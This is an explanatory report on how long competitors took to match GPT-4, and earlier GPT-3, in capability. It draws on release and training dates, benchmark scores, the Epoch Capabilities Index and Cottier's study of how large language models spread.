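# How long rivals took to reach GPT-4-level performance

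## What "GPT-4-level" means and when to start counting

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes by predicting one word after another. When OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, it was well ahead of anything competitors offered. The first clear match from a company that sells access to its model without releasing the model itself was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, about 12 months later. Google's Gemini Ultra came out a few weeks before Opus, but it is less clear whether it matched GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, took about 16 months. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and counting from then, Opus took about 19 months and Llama about 23.

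Both counts are right, for different purposes. Counting from March 2023 shows how long customers waited for an alternative to GPT-4. To measure how far Anthropic's or Meta's engineers were behind OpenAI's, the count has to start earlier, and it depends on tricky definitions of "finished" and "as good as".

Developers train a model like GPT-4 in two stages. In the main training run, or pre-training, many chips process an enormous collection of text and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, also called weights) until it predicts the next word well. The size of a run is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits GPT-4's total, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI, which keeps statistics on AI, estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25, or 21 followed by 24 zeros. Post-training then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant.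 For GPT-4 the main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer.

A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders can use it only as a service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

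### The two starting dates

The August 2022 date comes from one clause in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model. It states that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022" and that OpenAI's staff had been testing and "iteratively improving" it ever since. The card does not give the day, but OpenAI's technical report dates the start of work on a safer launch to "early August". This suggests that training ended near the beginning of the month, though staff could have begun that work on an unfinished model. The release came 225 days after 1 August and 195 days after 31 August.

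The release date is more certain. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March, and the programmer Simon Willison copied part of the announcement to his blog the same day. At first, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT subscribers use GPT-4 up to a cap, put outside developers on a waiting list, and held back the model's ability to read images. Still, members of the public could pay to use it from 14 March, which is the sense of "release" that matters for comparing it with rivals.

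"Finished training" is the weaker point. It most likely means that pre-training had ended, because OpenAI kept changing the model afterward. OpenAI used data from ChatGPT, which did not reach the public until the end of November 2022, to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group that tested early versions for dangerous abilities, never had the final version, which OpenAI said could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better.

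How much this matters depends on the kind of ability. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried, the pre-trained model did as well on average as the one with RLHF. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that RLHF tends to lower exam results unless the developer works to prevent it. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the pre-trained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, but it was much better after RLHF. So August 2022 is a fair date for when OpenAI had GPT-4's knowledge and exam skill, but it is too early for the assistant released in March 2023.

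OpenAI also gave durations, but they are inconsistent. In the announcement, it says it spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, which means making it follow instructions, stick to facts and refuse harmful requests. In the system card, it also gives six months, for safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launch. Another edition of the card, which readers quoted online, has eight months in the same sentence. That edition appears to be the older one, since the six-month version has an extra footnote saying that some safety work began even earlier, with tests on earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

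Six months before release is mid-September 2022, and eight months before is mid-July, when GPT-4 was still in training. Both figures can be right if the eight months include tests on the unfinished model and the six months cover only the concentrated work afterwards, and both are consistent with training ending in August. Neither figure shows how much of the delay OpenAI needed. The forecasters it hired predicted that waiting a further six months would slow the race between AI companies somewhat, and OpenAI released the model anyway, so the length of the pause was at least partly a choice, and a rival in more of a hurry could shorten it.

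### Finish lines and lags

A rival's model has several dates too. Its developer finishes training it, usually without saying so, then announces it, often with test scores that outsiders cannot yet check, and then opens it to the public. These dates can be months apart. Epoch AI dates OpenAI's later model o3 to 20 December 2024 by its announcement and to 16 April 2025 by the version that outsiders could use. Public access is the best end date for most purposes, because outsiders can then test the developer's claim. For an open-weight model, that is the day the parameters can be downloaded.

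These dates give three ways to measure a rival's lag. The lag from release runs from 14 March 2023 to the day the rival's model became publicly available. The lag from training runs from August 2022 to that same day. The training-to-training lag runs from the end of GPT-4's training to the end of the rival's, and is closest to what people mean when they ask how far behind a laboratory is.

Take Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic opened to the public on 4 March 2024. The lag from release is 356 days, or 11.7 months. Adding the 195 to 225 days during which OpenAI held GPT-4 back gives a lag from training of 551 to 581 days, between 18 and 19 months, and the "early August" remark favours the upper end. (Epoch AI uses the date in the model's version name, 29 February, which is why The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* has GPT-4 losing its lead in February.)

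For the training-to-training lag one also needs to know how long Anthropic held its model before release. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it was 90 days. The lag would then be 461 to 491 days, about 15 or 16 months. If Anthropic had instead taken exactly as long as OpenAI did, the answer would be 356 days, the same as the lag from release. In general:

lag from release = training-to-training lag + (rival's holding time − OpenAI's holding time)

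The lag from release is therefore a good estimate of the technical gap only when both companies take about equally long to release a trained model. If the rival takes less time than OpenAI took with GPT-4, the lag from release understates the gap. The lag from training overstates it, because it includes all the time the rival held its model before release, so it works as an upper limit.

### Three measuring instruments

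"GPT-4-level" here means performing at least as well on a stated test as the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. The test matters because the common ones measure rather different things.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 70.7% for the best outside model without special tuning for the test. These are "5-shot" scores, meaning that the prompt includes five worked examples before the question being scored. A developer who changes the number of examples, or has the model reason at length before it answers, can get a different score from the same model, so a rival's score is comparable to GPT-4's only if it was measured under the same conditions. OpenAI tested the pre-trained model, before RLHF, so MMLU is the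 test that best fits the August 2022 date.

In 2023 a gap of nearly 16 points made MMLU a useful measure, but it has become less useful since. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*, a page of statistics on that version, lists GPT-4's MMLU score as 86% and the best score of any model as 88%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figures are 36% and 97%. Because models far better than GPT-4 score close together at the top of MMLU, the test can show that a rival reached GPT-4's level but very little about how far the rival went past it.

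Chatbot Arena is a free website that LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in May 2023. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes it, a visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models, votes for the better one and only then learns which models they were. LMSYS turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If models A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the chance that a voter prefers A is

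1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. LMSYS at first updated the ratings vote by vote, as chess federations do. By December 2023 it had over 130,000 votes and switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all of them at once. That method suits models better than players, Arena's operators argued, because most models do not change from one match to the next. The votes come from ordinary conversations with finished assistants, so they reward good post-training in a way that MMLU does not. They also depend on who happens to visit and what they ask.

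Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models that never sat the same tests. Epoch AI explains it with chess as well: each model has a strength, each benchmark has a difficulty like that of a chess puzzle, and the pattern of results reveals both. In Epoch AI's *Overview* the count stands at 41 benchmarks. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

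where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, which governs how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, share a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model at 122, which is where Epoch AI's newest figures put GPT-4, should get roughly 13% and under 1%. Very hard tests therefore say almost nothing about models of GPT-4's generation, and the older, easier ones have to carry the comparison.

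The index's units are arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives every other model an interval, which in the current method has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the statistical model. A model needs at least four usable benchmark results to get a score. Epoch AI doesn't score models from before 2023 because their results are so sparse that the estimates could mislead. The index therefore can't be used to measure how long rivals took to match GPT-3.

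*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, concedes that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, but defends using one because it is simple and the results agree with expert judgement. Developers reported some of the input scores for their own models and may have picked flattering ones, though Epoch AI dilutes these with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune harder for well-known benchmarks. If so, the index dates the open-weight catch-up somewhat too early. Even with these faults, the index is the most useful of the three instruments for dating a match because it covers nearly all the candidates on one scale.

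### GPT-4 as a moving target

OpenAI replaced the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with a new one in June of that year, and the new one seems to have been slightly worse. At least it scored lower on both scales:

| Version of GPT-4 | Arena rating, December 2023 | ECI, mid-2026 (interval) | ECI, latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1201 | 125.96 (121.50–133.96) | 122 |
| June 2023 | 1152 | 121.80 (119.11–125.67) | 120 |

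The ratings from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) imply that voters would prefer the March version 57% of the time. The 49-point gap is about half the gap between the March version and the same month's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was rated 1106. The result surprised LMSYS, which wondered whether the site's visitors had changed over the summer or whether the March version had been retired from the site before it could face stronger opponents. LMSYS then brought the March version back, and it had kept its lead after 1,000 new votes.

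On the ECI, the mid-2026 gap is about four points. Epoch AI found that the best score among models of GPT-4's type rose by 6 points a year before September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length. At that pace, gaining four points takes about eight months, so the choice of version could in principle shift a rival's lag by that much.

The choice of GPT-4 version makes no difference for the closed models. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, Anthropic's Claude 2 (119.53) and Mistral Large (121.05), from the French company Mistral, fall short of both versions, and Claude 3 Opus (126.97) passes both. The choice does change the date for open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3 70B (122.65) beat the June version in April 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B (129.05) passed the March version three months later.

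Epoch AI recalculates every score in its index when new results come in, which can also change when a rival first counts as matching GPT-4. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)* lists the latest scores as 122 for the March version and 120 for the June version. A drop across all models wouldn't affect the comparison, but recalculation can also change their order. Qwen2-72B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in June 2024, was a quarter of a point behind the March version in the mid-2026 table and now ties with it. Counting a tie as a match would put the first open-weight match at about 15 months after GPT-4's release instead of 16.

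The date of a match also depends on how much certainty one requires. Claude 3 Opus leads the March version by one point, but the interval around GPT-4's score is more than twelve points wide, so on this index alone the lead could be noise. When Epoch AI studied the open-weight models of 2026, it counted a model as having caught up unless the older leader was significantly better, and found an average lag of four months. Requiring the newer model's central estimate to be strictly higher raised the average to six months. The choice of rule could matter more for GPT-4 because its score is so uncertain. Under a lenient enough rule, even Claude 2, released in July 2023, might count as a match, since its interval reaches 126.66. The lags of 12 and 16 months use a stricter rule, which requires a model's central estimate in the mid-2026 table to be at least as high as that of the March 2023 version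 of GPT-4.

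## After GPT-3: how rivals caught up from 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 is the obvious precedent for GPT-4 because it also put OpenAI ahead of its rivals. OpenAI described the closed, 175-billion-parameter model in a paper on 28 May 2020, and training it took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's index does not go back that far, so the dates when rivals first matched GPT-3 depend on developers' own papers and one researcher's judgement of them.

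Ben Cottier wrote *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation where he held a fellowship. The study took about 500 hours, mostly between April and August 2022. He wrote nine case studies and consulted about 30 experts. He found that DeepMind had trained a better model than GPT-3 seven months after GPT-3's publication, and that Meta had released one as good as GPT-3 after 23 months. The seven-month figure leaves out the long periods before OpenAI and DeepMind announced their models, and Cottier later doubted the 23-month figure.

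### What counted as a match

Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every word, and if its developer had used at least 10^23 FLOP to train it to predict text, about a third of what GPT-3 took. He admitted that compute is a flawed proxy for ability, since a developer can waste it, so he also compared test scores where he could find them. Otherwise, he relied on the model's size, its training data and what its developer wrote about it. He was typically about 80% confident in his judgment of whether a model qualified.

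By September 2022 he had found 13 models that passed, including GPT-3. Two of his nine case studies covered models that failed: PanGu-α, from a Chinese group led by Huawei and others, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the volunteer collective EleutherAI.

He applied a stricter standard to true replications. The developer had to train a model of the same design from scratch, and the model had to score within 2% of GPT-3 on the same benchmarks. He called the 2% threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and the choice matters because Meta's model only just qualified.

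### Gopher

DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company but ran its own research, built Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. It trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), as many as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and by Cottier's figures used nearly twice as much compute. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gopher beat the best earlier language model on about 81% of 124 tasks for which other developers had published results. The gains were largest on tasks such as reading comprehension and fact-checking, and smaller in logic and mathematics. These comparisons included other models as well as GPT-3, so Cottier's verdict that Gopher was "better" than GPT-3 is hard to dispute.

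Cottier's seven-month figure is less straightforward because it starts at GPT-3's publication but ends when DeepMind finished training Gopher, a 920-hour run in November and December 2020. DeepMind (2021) announced Gopher a year later, on 8 December 2021. Counting from publication to publication gives 18 months.

The training-to-training lag is harder to determine because OpenAI did not say when it finished training GPT-3. Cottier's best guess is October 2019, seven months before the paper. If that is right, DeepMind finished training Gopher about 14 months after OpenAI finished GPT-3, twice the headline figure. A release-to-release lag cannot be calculated because DeepMind never opened Gopher to the public.

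Seven months is still the right figure for the narrower question of how soon DeepMind had a better model after reading about GPT-3. But Cottier thought that speed was unusual and warned against generalising from it.

### The models in between

As far as Cottier could tell, no other company had a GPT-3-like model until about May 2021, and then several arrived within months of each other. The training dates below are his estimates, with 90% ranges that are one to eight months wide and narrowest for Gopher, OPT-175B and BLOOM. Cottier warns that his database is incomplete and that better sources may exist for some entries.

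| Model and developer | Training finished | Made public | Cottier's verdict against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA, Naver | About May 2021 | May 2021 | Even odds of being as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo, AI21 Labs | About June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | About July 2021 | By December 2021 | Better |
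| Yuan 1.0, Inspur | About July 2021 | October 2021 | Likely as good, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Baidu | About September 2021 | December 2021 | Likely as good, in Chinese |
| PaLM, Google | About November 2021 | April 2022 | Much better |
| OPT-175B, Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | Similar (later: worse) |
| BLOOM, BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | Similar (later: worse) |
| GLM-130B, Tsinghua University | By August 2022 | August 2022 | Probably better |

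Some of these verdicts rest on little evidence. Naver, an internet company, announced the Korean model HyperCLOVA in a press release, and estimates of its training compute differ by a factor of ten. Cottier spent only about two hours assessing GLM-130B. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU, four on a word-prediction test called LAMBADA and nine on a collection of varied tasks called BIG-bench-lite, but Cottier pointed out that developers tend to pick tests that suit them.

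Jurassic-1-Jumbo is the most relevant model for customers who wanted to buy an alternative to GPT-3. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had reportedly raised $34.5 million, announced it in August 2021 and sold access through its own service. If Cottier was right to call it similar to GPT-3, customers waited about 15 months for an alternative, somewhat longer than they later waited for Claude 3 Opus after GPT-4.

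### OPT-175B and the wait for open weights

Meta deliberately copied most of GPT-3's design for OPT-175B, including the number of parameters, so that outside researchers could study a model of that class (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). In May 2022 Meta published the smaller versions, up to 66 billion parameters. The full model was available only on request, which made it more open than GPT-3 but not open-weight. Researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply, and Cottier guessed that about 1,000 people would be eligible.

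Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard tasks, such as choosing the right ending for a story. With no worked examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and fell short on three. They left two tasks out of the averages because each seemed to favour one of the models. On the remaining 14, Cottier found OPT-175B about 2% less accurate than GPT-3, just within his limit.

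A margin that small is less certain than it looks. On one of the excluded tasks, a reading test called MultiRC, Meta's team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even by querying GPT-3 itself, which suggests that the two companies ran the test differently. GPT-3 had become famous for learning tasks from a few worked examples in the prompt, and Meta's chart of results with such examples also shows OPT behind, although Meta described the averages as similar in the text.

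After Cottier published, several readers told him that people who had used both OPT and GPT-3 found OPT far worse. One conceded that the comparison might be unfair, since OpenAI had improved GPT-3 by then. Cottier did not think this explained much, because Meta had mostly compared OPT with GPT-3's original scores from 2020. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. He also wrote that if he were starting again, he probably would not count OPT as a successful replication.

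If OPT doesn't count, the wait was longer than 23 months. GLM-130B came out after 26 months, but in October 2022 people still had to apply for its weights. Anyone could download BLOOM from July 2022, but it doesn't count if it was worse than GPT-3. Cottier was 90% confident that on 15 November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3's publication, no model was both clearly better than GPT-3 and free to download. The open-weight lag after GPT-3 was probably at least 26 months, and more than 29 on a strict definition, compared with 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B.

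Weaker open models existed earlier. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, and *GPT NeoX 20B* (2022) describes it as the largest dense model with public weights that its developers knew of. It had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3 and performed significantly worse.

### Compute, expertise and data

What held the others up? In the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle and engineering expertise as the second. He thought data and published research mattered much less. His comparison of GPT-3 with OPT-175B shows how fast the price fell (90% ranges in brackets):

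| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The second row is the roughest estimate because Cottier assumed that a project's total compute cost is about three times the cost of its final training run, based on his own judgement and one expert's opinion.

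Most of the sevenfold drop in the first row came from better chips. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, and Meta used the A100, which has a top speed two and a half times as high and more than twice the memory. Cottier put the combined advantage at up to six times. Meta also kept its chips busier. Each one averaged up to 147 trillion operations a second, or 47% of its top speed, while the reported figure for GPT-3 is 21%. With 992 chips, that comes to

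992 × 1.47 × 10^14 ≈ 1.46 × 10^17 FLOP per second

and at that rate Meta could have got through GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in about 25 days.

In practice, Meta's engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times over two months because of hardware failures, and they took more than 100 machines out of service. They estimate that it restarted automatically another 70 times or more. Training also repeatedly became unstable, making the model's predictions worse. The team would then go back to a saved copy and continue with smaller adjustments to the parameters. Cottier judged that a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more to get through a run like this.

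Money could partly make up for a lack of experience. Cottier estimated that with a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022, because they would have needed to succeed with almost no failed runs on cheap hardware of their own. With $10 million, four people with the minimum experience could have done it, because the budget would have covered failed runs and rented chips.

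Cottier estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as labour for an average project, with a range from 3 to 81. He left out the cost of finding and hiring people with rare skills, so salaries understate how much expertise mattered.

Data was cheaper still. Cottier estimated that collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost about $660,000 and that total compute cost about 31 times as much. That ratio implies roughly $20 million of compute, so it seems to describe a typical project rather than GPT-3, for which the ratio would be over 70. The shortage of ready-made datasets and free code for producing them delayed even EleutherAI by only about four weeks.

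Access to research was no great obstacle either, mainly because so much had been published. The developers of all nine models in the case studies had described their designs and training settings. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings and saved perhaps a month. Cottier thought that knowing the settings generally saves about 8% of the compute needed for a replication. Training software helped more. OPT, Jurassic-1, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B all used Nvidia's free Megatron-LM, which splits a large model across many chips. Cottier estimated that gaps in the free software delayed EleutherAI by two months, but Meta by only two weeks.

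One discovery could have made a real difference if it had come sooner. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6ND FLOP. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give a loss of about 2.00. Cottier looked for the cheapest combination with the same loss and got 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used. Equal loss does not guarantee equal scores on every test, but the saving is large. Meta had already finished training OPT-175B in January.

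### Means and conviction

Cost largely explains how far EleutherAI got toward its founding goal of replicating GPT-3. Its progress depended on CoreWeave, a cloud company that lent it chips for free to try out new hardware. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, estimated a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill for a full replication and lacked only the compute. Cottier thought that too high but still gave it more than 20%. BLOOM also needed a sponsor. French research agencies gave its makers, an open collaboration around the company Hugging Face, about €3 million for time on a public supercomputer. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3 equivalent built in the model's first two years had involved a well-funded AI company.

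Meta's 23-month delay is harder to explain by cost. If the project took 78 days and ended in January 2022, it began in October or November 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI's paper. Meta published roughly four months after training ended. It therefore spent less than three of the 23 months building the model, and a company of its size could have afforded even GPT-3's $49 million in 2020. Waiting gave Meta faster chips and free software, but the dates suggest that it wasn't trying to match GPT-3 for most of that period.

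Cottier came to a similar view of Google and DeepMind. He argued that both had the engineers, data and chips before May 2020 but lacked the insight that such models were useful and would predictably improve with size. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources before OpenAI did, but that building such models might not have been a priority. Cottier estimated that Google took 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with PaLM, and attributed the delay to a lack of interest in scaling.

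DeepMind needed less persuading. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that work on larger language models started soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This fits the order in which the three laboratories reached GPT-3's level: OpenAI first, then DeepMind, then Google. But this account relies on a few conversations, and Cottier conceded that many of his main conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

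If the large laboratories lacked conviction, OpenAI gave it to them by publishing GPT-3. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that helped others catch up, ahead of sponsored compute and free software. The paper itself attracted little attention. Web searches for GPT-3 stayed low for six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users began posting examples of code the model had written. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. On that reasoning, OpenAI would have stayed ahead for longer if it had kept GPT-3 quiet.

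### Delayed papers and unseen models

OpenAI and DeepMind did delay publication to some degree. Cottier assumed that testing a model and writing it up takes about three months. OpenAI took seven months with GPT-3 and DeepMind took 12 with Gopher, so he estimated delays of four and nine months. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held back the GPT-3 paper partly out of concern about speeding up the development of more general AI. DeepMind's motive for delaying the Gopher paper is less clear. Irving said DeepMind withheld the model's weights, code and data to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier supposed that the company delayed the paper for the same reason. He thought both delays probably slowed other developers significantly, but did not estimate by how much.

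Gopher stayed secret for a year, so other companies may also have matched GPT-3 without outsiders knowing. The most likely is Anthropic, founded by people who had made GPT-3 at OpenAI. A commenter on Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic matched GPT-3 internally in mid-2021, about six months after the company started, but gave no test results to support this. If the guess is right, a team that already knew how to build GPT-3 still needed half a year at a new company to match it, and did so about 20 months after the original finished training.

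## August 2022 to November 2023: GPT-4 without a match

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it had published anything about the model. Competitors learned about it in stages over the next seven months, and even then OpenAI told them what GPT-4 could do but not how to build it. By the end of November 2023, more than eight months after GPT-4's release, one company had claimed to match it, but none had shown this on a test that outsiders could check.

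### What rivals could see, and when

OpenAI itself had a good idea of GPT-4's quality well before August. It trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the model's loss, or prediction error, and C is the training compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute OpenAI used, while a and b determine how fast the rest shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's main run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and the prediction was accurate. Before the run ended, OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a programming test. Those predictions were mostly accurate, although they left out the 15 hardest problems and were too high for the easiest ones.

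Outsiders' first clue was ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. In the launch post, which Willison reproduces, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "an early demo of what's possible". The clue was misleading because ChatGPT then ran on a version of GPT-3.5. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, later told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it", perhaps because the staff had been testing GPT-4 for about three months by the time ChatGPT launched. A company that set out in December 2022 to match ChatGPT was trying to match a model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

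Some members of the public used GPT-4 in Bing before Microsoft named the model. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, began previewing a chatbot in the search engine in February 2023. Neowin reports that Microsoft at first mentioned only its own Prometheus model and an unnamed "next-generation" one. Many assumed the unnamed model was GPT-4, and on 14 March a Microsoft vice-president confirmed it in a post quoted by GeekWire, writing that anyone who had tried the preview in the previous five weeks had used an early version.

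Counting from the Bing preview, around 7 February, would add five weeks to every lag from release. The lag for Claude 3 Opus would be 391 days instead of 356. March is still the better starting point, because Microsoft had customised the model for search and outsiders could not be sure what they were testing.

### A report without a recipe

The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 described the model's abilities at length but gave few details of how it was built. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that the training text included public and licensed material. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the make-up of the dataset and the training method. The report's scaling graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot work out the total.

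OpenAI had been far more open about GPT-3, whose 2020 paper gave Meta and EleutherAI enough detail to copy much of the design. With GPT-4, rivals could see roughly how good their models had to be, but they had to work out for themselves how to build them.

OpenAI had cited both competition and safety, but its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave more weight to competition in an interview with The Verge the day after the release. In a passage quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, he said that GPT-4 was "not easy to develop" and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He also predicted that within a few years everyone would consider open-sourcing AI unwise.

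Many researchers disliked the secrecy. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained that the 98-page paper disclosed "*nothing*" about the training set, according to a copy of The Verge's article on downes.ca. Others mocked OpenAI's name, as Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*. OpenAI did say it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how much to publish. In early 2025, when a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing research, Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new approach was not its highest priority, according to Vice.

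### Where the rivals stood in March 2023

The report did allow a direct comparison with competitors. OpenAI set GPT-4 beside the best published result from any outside language model that had no special tuning for the test (all figures are percentages, except those for DROP, which uses a related score out of 100):

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional questions) | 86.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 (U-PaLM, Google) |
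| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 95.3 | 85.5 | 84.2 (LLaMA, Meta) |
| ARC (school science) | 96.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 (PaLM, Google) |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 87.5 | 81.6 | 85.1 (PaLM, Google) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0 | 48.1 | 26.2 (PaLM, Google) |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | 64.1 | 70.8 (PaLM, Google) |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 92.0 | 57.1 | 58.8 (Minerva, Google) |

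On four of the seven tests, the best outside model was within two points of GPT-3.5. It was somewhat better than GPT-3.5 on WinoGrande and DROP and much worse at programming. Judging by what they had published, OpenAI's rivals were about one model generation behind.

The comparison was not perfectly fair. On DROP, for example, GPT-4's prompt contained three worked examples and PaLM's only one, and OpenAI had included some of GSM-8K's training questions in GPT-4's training data. But on MMLU the conditions were the same for both models, and GPT-4 still led by a wide margin.

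Google looked like the strongest challenger, since it had built most of the models in the last column. Its 540-billion-parameter PaLM dated from April 2022, but Epoch AI lists it as unreleased. Anthropic introduced Claude, its first public model, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Claude's distance behind GPT-4 is hard to judge because OpenAI did not include it in its comparison and Epoch AI has no score for Claude 1.3, the April 2023 update.

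Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The company meant to give only approved researchers access to the weights, but they leaked within about a week. The largest version scores 109.32 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly 17 points below the March version of GPT-4.

### The attempts of 2023

None of the models that followed closed the gap. These are the scores in Epoch AI's mid-2026 table:

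| Model and developer | Version released in 2023 | ECI (interval) | Points below March GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, Anthropic | 11 July | 119.53 (115.97–126.66) | 6.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, Meta | 18 July | 113.14 (109.14–116.76) | 12.8 |
| Claude Instant 1.2, Anthropic | 9 August | 120.53 (117.29–125.18) | 5.4 |
| Mistral 7B, Mistral | 27 September | 111.36 (108.25–114.82) | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI | 6 November | 117.87 (110.16–122.42) | 8.1 |
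| Claude 2.1, Anthropic | 21 November | 118.20 (114.11–123.14) | 7.8 |
| Yi-34B, 01.AI | 22 November | 117.40 (114.48–121.38) | 8.6 |

Google was the first large rival to respond, releasing PaLM 2 in May. Epoch AI has no score for PaLM 2, but Gemini 1.0 Pro, which Google released in December, scores 116.93, nine points below GPT-4. This suggests that PaLM 2 did not match GPT-4 either, since Google would have had little reason to release Gemini 1.0 Pro if it already had a model that good seven months earlier. The evidence is weak because Gemini 1.0 Pro was not the largest Gemini model.

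Anthropic came closest to GPT-4, but there is no sign that its public models got any closer between July and November. Claude 2 scored about six points below GPT-4 in July. Claude Instant, a smaller and cheaper model, scored a point higher than Claude 2 in August, and Claude 2.1 scored a point lower than Claude 2 in November. The intervals are too wide to rank the three. Claude 2.1's main selling point was that it could read longer documents, which may be one reason its score did not rise.

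Llama 2 70B, Meta's best open model at the time, improved on the largest LLaMA by less than four points. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) later retested it on mathematics, programming, trivia and general knowledge, scaling each of the four tests so that the best model of the period got 100. Llama 2 averaged only 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper of OpenAI's two main models.

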